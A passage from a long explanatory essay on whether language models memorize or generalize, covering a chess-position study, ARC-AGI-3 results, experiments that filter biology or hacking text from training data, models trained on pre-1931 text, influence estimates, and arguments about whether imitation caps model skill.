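
Researchers had often suspected that models do well on CVEFixes, a collection of repairs to publicly known security flaws, because they remember the repairs. Surprisingly, sensitivity was below 0.1 for all the models. On Defects4J, a similar collection of ordinary bugs, it was 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other repair benchmarks. Djiré and colleagues conclude that models may be generalizing from this material.

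That may be right, but a model that does badly from the start can also get a low score, because the score measures a fall in performance and such a model has little room to fall. A model that labelled every program "vulnerable", for example, would have a sensitivity of zero. High scores are ambiguous too, as Djiré and colleagues acknowledge, since a model may fail on the changed prompt because it never learned enough about the topic. The sensitivity score is therefore useful only alongside the model's raw success rate.

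### Fifteen hundred chess positions

Test questions that have been online for years are a poor place to look for generalization. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, turned to a game whose simple rules lead to about 10⁴³ possible positions. Popular openings fill books and websites, but nearly all other positions are absent from any corpus. The researchers put together three sets of 500 positions:

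- The familiar positions come from well-known openings. Each occurs at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players.
- The near-familiar positions result from ten random legal moves by each side from the normal starting position. None of them is in the database, but they still look like the early part of a game.
- The artificial positions have the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. Many could never arise in a real game.

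Each model received a position as a line of text and had to output the best move with a short justification. Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player, then scored the move in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn:

loss = value of the position before the move − value after it

Both values are from the moving side's point of view, and the loss can't go below 0 or above 1,000. A loss under 10 means the move was practically as good as Stockfish's choice, and a loss well over 100 is a blunder. Illegal moves count as 1,000 because they lose the game under the strict rules.

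The study covers three generations of OpenAI's GPT models and one model each from Google and Anthropic. Only GPT-5 ran with both minimal and moderate reasoning, writing either very little or a good deal of intermediate text before its answer. The others ran without reasoning or with as little as their settings allowed. The table gives the percentage of illegal moves, followed by the average loss in centipawns.

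| Model | Familiar | Near-familiar | Artificial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 63% / 648 | 82% / 893 | 96% / 989 |
| GPT-4o | 14% / 175 | 28% / 514 | 68% / 849 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3% / 56 | 21% / 441 | 65% / 838 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% / 9 | 0% / 70 | 12% / 287 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% / 14 | 8% / 207 | 52% / 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2% / 35 | 17% / 434 | 72% / 830 |

(The GPT rows are for moves written as a start square and a target square, and the last two rows are for standard chess notation. The choice of notation didn't change the overall pattern.)

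Pleiss and colleagues compared the models with a program that picks a legal move at random. Without moderate reasoning, the GPT models did worse than this program in every set, except for GPT-5 in familiar positions. The comparison puts the GPT models at a disadvantage, because the random program never makes an illegal move. When the researchers excluded illegal moves, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost 26 centipawns per move in familiar positions, about a quarter of what the random program lost. But without moderate reasoning, none of the GPT models beat random play in artificial positions. Leela Chess Zero, a neural network that learned by playing against itself, without any human games, lost an average of 25 centipawns per move across all three sets and made no illegal moves.

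Pleiss and colleagues conclude that the models are good at recalling familiar patterns but bad at generalizing. They regard the illegal moves as their best evidence, because the rules are the same in every position. They argue that a player who knew the rules might take longer on an unfamiliar board but wouldn't break the rules more often. They also suspect that reasoning mainly helps a model use what it has stored.

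### What the illegal moves show

Although the rules are the same in every position, a careless move is more likely to be illegal in the artificial positions because the player is more often in check. A player in check, meaning that their king is under attack, has to deal with the attack immediately, and often only a few moves do so. The side to move was in check in 54% of the artificial positions, compared with 3.4% of the near-familiar and 0.4% of the familiar ones. Depending on the model, 57% to 97% of the illegal moves in the artificial set came from positions where the side to move was in check.

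For GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, nearly all the illegal moves were of this kind. It made an illegal move in 21.9% of the artificial positions with a check and in only 0.9% of those without one. That looks more like a specific weakness in noticing checks than a general inability to apply the rules to a strange board. The models that didn't reason had a broader problem. Even in positions without a check, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves rose from 32.7% in the near-familiar set to 51.7% in the artificial one.

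Claude's figure of 72% is inflated for a different reason. Pleiss and colleagues limited its output to 1,024 tokens, and it reached the limit in 200 of the 500 artificial positions. Each time, it had begun to reason in ordinary text, although the prompt asked for the move in a fixed format. These are real failures to follow the format but not failures to understand chess, and the rate without them is 54.3%.

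The near-familiar set seems to be the best evidence against the paper's more pessimistic conclusions, because it shows that GPT-5 could apply what it had stored about chess to positions it had never seen. None of the set's 500 positions was in the database, and each followed ten random moves by each side, so it is very unlikely that many appeared elsewhere in the corpus. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made no illegal moves, and its average loss of 70 centipawns was less than a sixth of its loss with minimal reasoning.

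Two of the statistics that Pleiss and colleagues use to argue that reasoning relies on familiar patterns are weak evidence. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's loss was about 16 times as high in artificial positions as in familiar ones, and with moderate reasoning it was about 25 times as high. But reasoning reduced the loss in both sets, and the ratio grew because the loss in familiar positions was already close to zero. Leela, a strong chess engine, also showed a 14-fold difference in average loss across the three sets, from 3.9 to 53.7 centipawns, so a large ratio doesn't show that a system can't play chess.

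The other statistic is the improvement per 1,000 tokens of reasoning, which was 22.5% in familiar positions and 3.8% in artificial ones. GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens on a familiar position and 17,000 on an artificial one. Since the loss can't fall by more than 100%, even perfect play in the artificial positions would have reduced it by only 5.9% per 1,000 tokens.

People also do worse on random positions. In a 1973 experiment by Chase and Simon, a chess master who saw a position from a real game for a few seconds could reconstruct it much better than a beginner, but had almost no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Strong players, too, depend on stored patterns. Pleiss and colleagues accept that people might also choose weaker moves on such boards, but they didn't test any people. For rule-following, they cite an experiment in which both experts and novices made errors less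 than 1% of the time when looking for checks in an unfamiliar notation, a much simpler task than choosing a legal move. The people could also see a board, whereas the models had to reconstruct one from a line of letters and digits. Unusual positions may break into unusual tokens, which would make this harder for the same reason that counting the r's in "strawberry" was hard.

The study gives good evidence that models from 2023 to early 2026, when answering almost immediately, played chess much better in familiar positions. It can't show how much of the difference is due to memory, because the three sets of positions also differ in the number of pieces, the number of legal moves and the frequency of checks. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge this and add that separating these factors would require control over the training data.

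### Games without instructions

Pleiss and colleagues cite ARC-AGI-3 as further evidence of weak generalization. It is the newest benchmark based on Chollet's ideas, and the leading models scored below 1% on it at its release in March 2026. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize keeps the test games hidden so that nobody can memorize them.

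The scores soon rose. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 was still at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18% in May. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of scores on all three versions of the benchmark, lists Claude Opus 5 at 30% in July. For November, it lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 98%.

Part of this rise comes from the scaffold. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard harness a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The alternative, a provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

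A fair comparison over time requires keeping the harness fixed. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol's much-quoted 7.8%, from July, came from the standard harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best standard score in early December was Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon at 49.8%. The improvement is smaller than the headline figures suggest but still very large for five months.

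Neither harness gives the model any information about the games. The adapter helps the model remember what it has already tried, which is unrelated to memorizing training text. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning setting at "none", according to TNW. In the chess study, turning reasoning down was enough to reduce GPT-5 to random play in artificial positions.

GPT-6 Astra's recorded play looks like problem-solving rather than recall of memorized games. ARC Prize observed that the model turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and made up its own shorthand to track the state of play. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. A leak is still possible, because ARC Prize has to run the games through the developer's servers to test a commercial model, which is why it calls this set "semi-private".

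Practice on similar games is harder to rule out. Developers can use thousands of small puzzle games for reinforcement learning, and keeping the test games hidden doesn't show how closely they resemble the ones a model practiced on. Mercury 3 Preview, a model from Inception, scored 88.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 61.8% on ARC-AGI-2, the older versions of the benchmark, in October but only 0.17% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.8% on the same three versions. For both models, a high score on one kind of unfamiliar problem was a poor guide to the score on the next kind. Either the models had learned something specific to the older puzzles, or the games require abilities that the puzzles don't, such as exploring and planning over many steps.

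The ARC results don't show how today's models would do on the artificial chess positions, and someone would have to rerun that test to find out. But the results do weaken the chess paper's broader suggestion that newer generations of models were improving at recall without becoming much more adaptable. Pleiss and colleagues based that suggestion on three GPT models, the latest released in August 2025, and within about a year newer models were solving hidden games from scratch.

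### Recall and method in one answer

Someone who works out 47 × 8 in her head probably learned by heart at school that 4 × 8 is 32 and 7 × 8 is 56. She turns the 32 into 320 and adds 56 to get 376, though she may never have seen 47 × 8 before. She needed both memory and a method, so it would make little sense to ask which one produced her answer.

Language models can combine memorized text with new analysis. To find an unknown flaw in network code, a model has to get the details of the network protocol right, and it may well have memorized passages of the official standard nearly word for word. The new part is identifying a function that doesn't handle a case the standard allows. A test for verbatim recall might detect memorized text throughout the resulting bug report, even though the flaw was not in any training corpus.

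An experiment by Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, shows that a model can memorize more without generalizing less. They took six older models and five benchmarks, slipped 50 questions from each benchmark into the training data, and kept another 950 out. Then they trained several versions of each model, changing only how strongly the training rewarded confident recall:

training loss = (1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × sharpened loss

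The ordinary loss is cross-entropy. The sharpened loss is also cross-entropy, but calculated after exaggerating the differences between the model's probabilities, so that a token twice as likely as another becomes about a thousand times as likely. This adds a heavy penalty whenever a wrong token is more likely than the correct one. At α = 0 training is normal, and raising α increases the pressure to memorize.

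As α increased from 0 to 1, accuracy on the leaked questions rose by roughly 3 to 38 points in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, while accuracy on the other questions hardly changed. This fits with Morris and colleagues' findings on capacity, since fifty questions use almost none of a model's capacity. The results also mean that an evaluator who catches a model reciting test answers can't conclude that the model is unable to solve such problems.

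Test questions also differ from the training data by degrees. A new question might change only the names in a stored one, or also the numbers. It might need the same method in a different setting, or a method that the corpus never applies to such problems. Evaluators can test at each of these distances and report where the model begins to fail. Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of published physics problems, 89% after a change of names and 35% after a change of numbers. It has probably stored many of the answers. Suppose a second model still solves 85% with new numbers but only 30% when the same law of physics applies in an unfamiliar setting. It has learned to carry out the calculation but often can't tell when to use it. A student or an engineer could still rely on the second model for routine problems, but the first would be useful only for problems already published with the same numbers.

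## What happens to abilities when the training data is changed

Researchers who train their own models can control the training data, which was not possible in the chess study, so they can test the corpus view as a causal claim. If a model has an ability because of certain text, a model trained the same way without that text should lack the ability.

### Taking out the biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of filtering text related to biological weapons out of the training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on the full corpus. For the others, the researchers used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on risky biology, then flagged every text that contained at least two of those terms. The strictest filter deleted all flagged texts, about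 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models were trained on a little of the remaining text twice, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used a public multiple-choice test of facts related to biological threats but harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, and the unfiltered model got only about 50%. So they also used a version that doesn't show the model the options together. They took its answer to be the one of the four that it gave the highest probability, adjusted for length. On this version the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension hardly changed.

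The filtered models were also hard to retrain. O'Brien and colleagues trained them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, and the models still resisted learning it far better than any model with safeguards added after training. Earlier researchers had usually undone such safeguards within a few hundred steps. One of the safeguards O'Brien and colleagues tested, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. It quickly stopped working after further training on harmless articles, but the same training had no effect on the filtered models. One would expect this if circuit breaking hides facts that are still stored in the weights, whereas the filtered models never stored them.

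However, the filtered models could still use the facts when the prompt supplied them. In another test, O'Brien and colleagues asked 1,000 questions based on biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the paper's abstract, which contained the answer. They had presumably learned to read scientific abstracts by training on the other 92% of the corpus. The models therefore needed the deleted text to recall the facts, but not to understand and apply them.

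O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology, on the theory that this would make a model safer than filtering alone. They had another model rewrite the risky documents with errors and mixed the results into the training data. This often raised the filtered models' test scores. The false documents can't have taught the correct facts, so the higher scores evidently didn't reflect more of the knowledge that the test is supposed to measure. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the biological vocabulary made the models better at guessing.

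A later experiment suggests that making a model larger doesn't make up for missing text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models of very different sizes. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other abilities for the same loss of medical ability. The filtering had a greater effect on larger models, and the largest did about as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing.

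### Taking out the hacking

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, ran a similar comparison on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has nearly 3 trillion weights that anyone can download. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as post-training increased, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the improvement to security material in a middle stage of training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both from the training of the version it released in October 2026. It kept the general coding data, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

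Moonshot tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The older Kimi K3 solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

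The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the 57-point improvement over Kimi K3. Much of what the security data taught may also be learnable from ordinary programming tasks, so the security data might have added far more than 9.5 points if Moonshot had added only that data to Kimi K3. The result therefore doesn't show that the security data was responsible for a sixth of the improvement and everything else for five-sixths. Dividing a gain between a model and its scaffold has the same problem.

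The comparison also can't show how a model would do if it had never been trained on any security text. Moonshot started from the weights of Kimi K3, which already held a fair amount of security knowledge, and that knowledge was still there. When British and American government testers had Kimi K3 attack a simulated corporate network, it got to step 17 of 32 on average, according to the US standards agency NIST. The best American models averaged 28.5.

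(Other developers filter too, but few publish a comparison. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers excluded malware and collections of exploits from its training data, and rates its remaining ability to attack systems as "competent but clearly bounded". Without an unfiltered version of Beam, readers can't tell how much of that is due to the filter.)

Filtering reduced biology scores to chance but left most of the hacking ability. One reason is surely that O'Brien and colleagues filtered the biology data from the start of training. Another is that the tasks differ. Nobody can work out from general principles which mutations turned up in a particular flu experiment, so a model that never saw the answer in training has to guess. An attack on a program depends heavily on how programs use memory, which a model can learn from ordinary code. Moonshot's test also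 provides the source code and a hint, much as the biology test with abstracts provided the relevant facts, so a model without the specialist text could do a good deal with the material in either prompt.

### A model from 1930

Filters always miss something, and it is hard to list everything that might teach a model to program. A more drastic approach is to train only on text written before there were computers to program. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The researchers also trained a "modern twin" on recent web pages, with the same architecture and the same amount of computing, so any difference between the two should come from the text.

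Levine and colleagues used HumanEval, a set of short Python programming exercises, to test whether such a model can learn to program. They tested pairs of old-text and web-trained models of increasing size. Each prompt contained a few Python functions as examples, followed by the start of a new function for the model to complete. A model had 100 attempts at each exercise, and they counted the exercise as solved if at least one attempt worked.

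That is a generous standard. If a model has a probability p of success on each independent attempt, then

probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

When p is 1%, this comes to 63%. But a 1% success rate is far too low to count as a capability in the sense of reliable success.

Even by this standard, the old-text models did far worse than the web-trained ones, though they improved slowly and steadily with scale. All their correct programs were either single lines, such as adding two numbers, or small changes to one of the examples in the prompt. In the most interesting case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and the exercise was to write the decoder. The model copied the line that shifts the letters and correctly changed a plus to a minus.

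Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, because people wrote about ciphers and subtraction long before 1931, and the model could have applied those ideas to the unfamiliar notation in the prompt. But the line contains only three plus or minus signs, so a model that copied it and flipped one at random would be right a third of the time and would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts. The success rate on single attempts would be better evidence, as would an exercise whose reverse operation looks less like the original.

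The gap between the twins is good evidence that a model of this size needs modern text, presumably including code, to program at all well. The older model's other weaknesses may not all come from the missing century of text, because software transcribed the old pages from scans and made many mistakes. In a separate experiment, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on such transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

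On standard tests, the older model scored worse than its twin on average, but leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two were similar in basic language understanding and arithmetic, so the century the training text comes from seems to matter little for those abilities.

The date limit isn't perfect either. The model produces some correct details about the Second World War and the United Nations, so some later text must have got into the corpus, perhaps in modern introductions to old books. A little writing about computers could have got in the same way, although the poor results on Python suggest that there wasn't much.

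Because the talkie project published both twins, other researchers can compare them on tasks where training on old text should help. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses 187 texts written between 1831 and 1930 to test whether a model gives the period's own answer a higher probability than wrong or anachronistic ones. On passages with missing words or sentences, the 1930 model chose correctly 39.5% of the time and its twin 18.2%. On questions of knowledge and inference, the scores were 44.0% and 34.1%.

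Each model does best on the kind of text it learned from. Talkie, the older model, may have an unfair advantage, because Underwood and colleagues took many of their texts from a large public collection of digitized books that its corpus may well include. They checked four modern models for signs of memorization and found none, but they didn't check talkie. When models had to write their own answers, the best commercial models beat the historical ones, even though they were trained mostly on modern text.

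Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, used a still earlier cutoff date. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion weights and was trained on 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913, nearly all of them in books from Harvard's libraries. They took particular care to keep out later text, deleting library stamps, web addresses and later editors' notes. To check the result, they measured how improbable descriptions of 2,344 historical events were under the model. This improbability rose for events after 1913, whereas under a modern model it stayed about the same for events from 1700 to 2025.

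The table shows their scores for base models on two sets of school science questions (ARC) and on HellaSwag, a test in which the model chooses the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Guessing would score about 25% on each.

| Model | Latest training text | Weights | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
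| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

TypewriterLM has more than four times as many weights as GPT-2 XL, but it does worse on two of the tests and about equally badly on the third. The models differ in too many ways for the table to isolate the effect of the date. TypewriterLM, for instance, was trained for about two and a half passes over a small corpus. Luo and colleagues point out that a historical model may fail a modern test because the wording is unfamiliar, even if it could handle the reasoning.

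### The same text in different models

If the training data alone determined what a model can do, models trained on the same text would have the same abilities. Betker's claim that large enough models converge on their dataset is close to this view. Researchers can test the view by training models with different numbers of weights on the same text.

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two sizes of Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion weights) at many points during base training. They wrote prompts in which a superficial pattern points to the wrong answer. For example, a prompt might contain 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3, followed by the problem 68 − 60. The answers count upwards, so a model that follows the pattern gives 4 instead of subtracting to get 8.

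The smaller model tended to follow the pattern. On a similar task that involved counting letters, it scored near 0% throughout training. The larger model did the calculation more often, but erratically. On one such test it scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, while its scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable. Wen and colleagues showed that a single training step barely changes the behavior, so the swings aren't just random variation from one step to the next. They suggest that general methods and shallow habits compete for limited room in the weights, and that recent training text determines which one prevails.

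The model could probably subtract all along, but this kind of prompt did not always get it to do so. It is unlikely to have forgotten how to subtract and relearned it within 40 billion tokens. Harding and Sharadin would describe the 0% as a failure to try. But the swings can also matter after training. Wen and colleagues gave two versions of the larger model the same additional training in mathematics. The version saved after 4.5 trillion tokens then scored 36.3% on a set of difficult science questions, while the one saved after 4.9 trillion scored only 29.8%.

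A second experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, invented eight creatures with nonsense names and sorted them into a family tree. Creatures on the same branch shared properties, which also had nonsense names. The researchers mixed sentences about the creatures into the training data of existing models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. The sentences gave one extra property to only one creature, and the researchers tested whether a model would extend it to that creature's closest relative. A person who learns that robins have a certain kind of bone will expect it in sparrows more than in whales.

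The models likewise gave the extra property a higher probability for the close relative than they gave comparable properties for distant creatures. The difference disappeared when Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties, which were the only clue to the family tree. But given identical sentences, smaller models generalized more strongly along the tree, while larger ones memorized the individual facts faster. Models that had already trained on more unrelated text also generalized more.

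Sobotka and colleagues suggest that small models can't memorize the separate facts fast enough, so grouping the creatures is easier. Even a model with 70 million weights can store far more than a few dozen short facts, so total storage can't be the obstacle.

The larger models may have produced this result because they matched the frequencies in the training data more closely, as Betker would expect, and not because they reasoned worse. The training text mentioned the extra property thousands of times but never with the close relative, so a model that predicts this text well should give that combination a low probability. Wen and colleagues' tests, by contrast, had a right answer, and the larger model found it more often.

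Both experiments are evidence against the claim that the dataset alone determines what a model can do, at least at the model sizes tested. They don't refute Betker's claim, which covers only models with enough weights.

### How to trace a skill to a document

Filtering shows what happens when a whole topic is missing. People who want to know which particular documents gave a model a skill face a harder problem. The direct method is to delete one document, train the model again and see what changes, but nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. Influence estimates are a shortcut. In the version that Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested, the calculation works roughly like this:

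1. Choose a test problem and measure the model's loss on the correct answer, meaning how improbable the model finds it.
2. Calculate how a tiny change in each weight would alter that loss.
3. Go backwards through the training run, one step at a time, to calculate how giving a block of text slightly less influence would have changed the final weights.
4. Combine the two results to estimate how much the block raised or lowered the loss.

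Suppose a block of text increased one weight by 0.002, and the loss on the test problem falls by 3 for every unit this weight increases. The block then lowered the loss by about 0.006 through that weight, and adding up the effects through all the weights gives the block's score. This estimate is exact only for tiny changes, and deleting a block isn't a tiny change. Researchers therefore have to check the scores by deleting some blocks, retraining, and measuring the correlation between the predicted and real effects. A correlation of 1 means the scores rank the effects perfectly, and 0 means they do no better than chance.

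To control exactly where a skill came from, Lee and colleagues trained small models, with 86 million and 152 million weights, on equal parts web text and computer-generated arithmetic. The arithmetic included single operations and problems that multiply first and then add. They tested the models on 200 problems that add first and then multiply, such as (7 + 45) × 3. The larger model solved all 200 after a third of its training, although it had never been trained on a problem in that order. Control models trained without the arithmetic text solved none.

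In this set-up, arithmetic text was necessary for the skill, even though it contained no solutions to the 200 problems. The ability is a property of the trained model, although the text caused it.

The influence estimates were much less successful at finding the important blocks. As the calculation worked backwards through the smaller model's whole training run, the quantity it carried grew by at least 0.4% per step. Over 30,518 steps, that multiplies the quantity by about 10⁵³, which is more than an ordinary 32-bit number can hold, and nearly 45% of the scores came out infinite or undefined. When Lee and colleagues capped the growth, every block got a finite score, but the correlation with actual retraining was only 0.17 to 0.22, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. A developer could have published those scores as a table of shares, and readers could not have told from the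 numbers alone that they were wrong.

The method worked over short stretches of training, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.99 for windows of 100 steps in the larger model. But even accurate scores applied only to the run they came from. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks again in runs with a different random seed, batch size or training algorithm, the correlation between the new and old rankings was only −0.01 to 0.09.

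The blocks in this experiment were largely interchangeable, so chance details of training determined which ones had the most effect. Similarly, a child learning to multiply from a workbook might finally understand the method on page 12, or on page 30 if the pages were in a different order. A document that is the only source for some fact might have a more stable influence, but the experiment didn't test that.

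The *kinds* of text that mattered did stay the same between runs. To measure how much the larger model relied on each kind, Lee and colleagues went back to a point in its training where it could solve 17 of the 200 problems. They continued training from there several times, each time leaving out the same number of blocks of one kind.

| Text left out | Example | Problems solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
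| Worked examples | 17, multiply by 2, add 6, with the result of each step, in the format of the test | 0 |
| Single facts | 88 × 2 = 176 | 126 |
| Programs | x = 17, then x = x × 2 | 139 |
| Descriptions in words | "Start with 17. Multiply by 2 to get 34." | 144 |
| Blocks chosen at random | | 148 |

The worked examples were clearly essential for passing this test, but it is less clear that they were essential for arithmetic, because they were also the only text in the same format as the test. A model trained without them might be able to do the calculation but fail to set out the answer in the required format. Testing that model with problems in ordinary words would help show whether it lacked the arithmetic or only the format.

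Text can also help a model learn a skill without containing any examples of it. Lee and colleagues trained one small model on computer code and another on web text, neither of which included arithmetic, and then briefly trained both on the same arithmetic data. The model that started with code solved 130 of the 200 problems, and the one that started with web text solved 26. A model trained only on code solved none, so the code had not taught addition or multiplication, but it had made arithmetic much easier to learn. Influence scores calculated over the arithmetic data would attribute none of the result to the code.

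## Whether learning from human text limits a model to human skill

The retraining experiments show that a model's skills depend heavily on the text it learned from. Some people conclude that a model therefore can't become more skilled than the people who wrote the text. This claim is called the imitation cap here, and the argument for it runs as follows:

1. A language model's skill comes from what people have written.
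2. A learner that reproduces other people's output can't exceed the skill of its source.
3. Language models are learners of this kind.
4. Therefore, a model's skill will level off at or near the human level.

Several well-known researchers hold weaker forms of this view. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) wrote that imitating people "in isolation has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" in many important areas. They warned that a system that never tests its ideas against the world will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". They expect reinforcement learning to get past this limit. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is now pursuing superintelligence with the methods behind game-playing AI, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*.

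Others think the limit applies to new ideas. In *« Les IA ne savent pas sauter »* ("AIs can't jump"), Imperatrice (2026) reports that Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks current models can't make the intellectual leap to a new idea. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* (2026), the sociologist Harry Collins accepts that computers can make discoveries beyond human reach when the rules or the data are fixed. But he thinks frontier science also involves deciding what to look for and what counts as a result, and that scientists do this as members of a community.

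### What people write down without knowing it

Models learn many skills from people who already had them, but people also write about events they couldn't have predicted. *Aren’t AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, on the website for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the example of a medical report. On the third day a patient becomes confused and starts to shake, and the report continues "Serum ammonia levels were found to be". Whether the next word is "elevated" or "normal" depends on the patient's blood. The doctor only had to copy the result from the laboratory, but a model has to predict it from the symptoms. A model trained on enough reports might learn connections between symptoms and blood chemistry that no doctor has noticed.

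*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from the same website, gives an example from astronomy. In the late 1500s Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets night after night. He never discovered the laws of their motion, which Johannes Kepler later worked out from his data. A model trained only on text from before 1602 would predict the entries in Brahe's journal better if it could work out when Mars would appear to reverse direction in the sky. Training would therefore favor weights that captured the laws of planetary motion, even though nobody had written them down yet.

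Collins discusses BACON, a program that people in the 1980s credited with rediscovering Kepler's laws. He objects that BACON found a pattern in numbers that already fitted the laws, while Kepler had to separate good data from noise. A model trained on Brahe's journal would have a harder task than BACON because it would have to deal with his errors. But Brahe would still have decided what to measure, so the example doesn't fully answer Collins's objection.

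### Writing a list and predicting it

Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, argued in a 2023 post that a learner can exceed its source, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The writer picks two primes, say 83 and 97, multiplies them, and writes "8051, 83, 97". Anyone who can multiply can do this. But a model that has read only "8051" has to factor the number to predict what comes next.

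Training rewards the model for factoring 8051. There are 21 two-digit primes, so a model that guesses evenly among them gives 83 a probability of 1/21, and its loss is ln 21, or about 3. A model that can factor 8051 has a loss of almost zero. The person who wrote the list never needed to factor anything, so their skill doesn't limit how much the model could gain by improving. Yudkowsky used the example to show that the training task keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level, though he didn't expect the models of the time to factor products of large primes.

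He made a similar point about mistakes. A person needs no special skill to make a mistake, but predicting which mistake she will make could require knowing her very well. An actress can play a clumsy person convincingly without being clumsy herself.

A commenter on the post agreed that predicting internet text doesn't limit a model to human intelligence, but thought parts of the reasoning were wrong. Yudkowsky had written that a model's training task "is harder than being an actual human". The commenter replied that brains also learn by predicting what they will sense next, and that this task has no upper limit either. A physicist who analyzes particle collisions, for example, is predicting extremely complicated data. The commenter therefore saw little sense in asking which task is harder without specifying how well it must be done. GPT-4 would fail at much of what people do, but it predicts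 text better than they can.

The commenter's other objection matters more for the imitation cap. The fact that training would reward an ability is weak evidence that a model will learn it, just as wanting to predict winning lottery numbers doesn't enable people to do so. A model would waste much of its limited computing power trying to predict random mistakes. The easiest way to predict systematic mistakes may be to copy the faulty reasoning behind them, which would give the model the same fault.

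Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to rebut the claim that imitation can't make a model smarter than the text it imitates. The commenter agreed that this claim is wrong, but the two still disagreed about whether the post had given good reasons for rejecting it.

### Eleven judges

A learner can also do better than its sources by combining them. Suppose 11 judges answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if at least six of them are. The chance that exactly k are right is the number of ways to choose k judges out of 11, times 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ. Adding this up for k from 6 to 11 gives

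probability that the majority is right ≈ 0.75

So the group is right about 75% of the time, although none of its members does better than 60%. With 101 such judges, the figure rises to about 98%.

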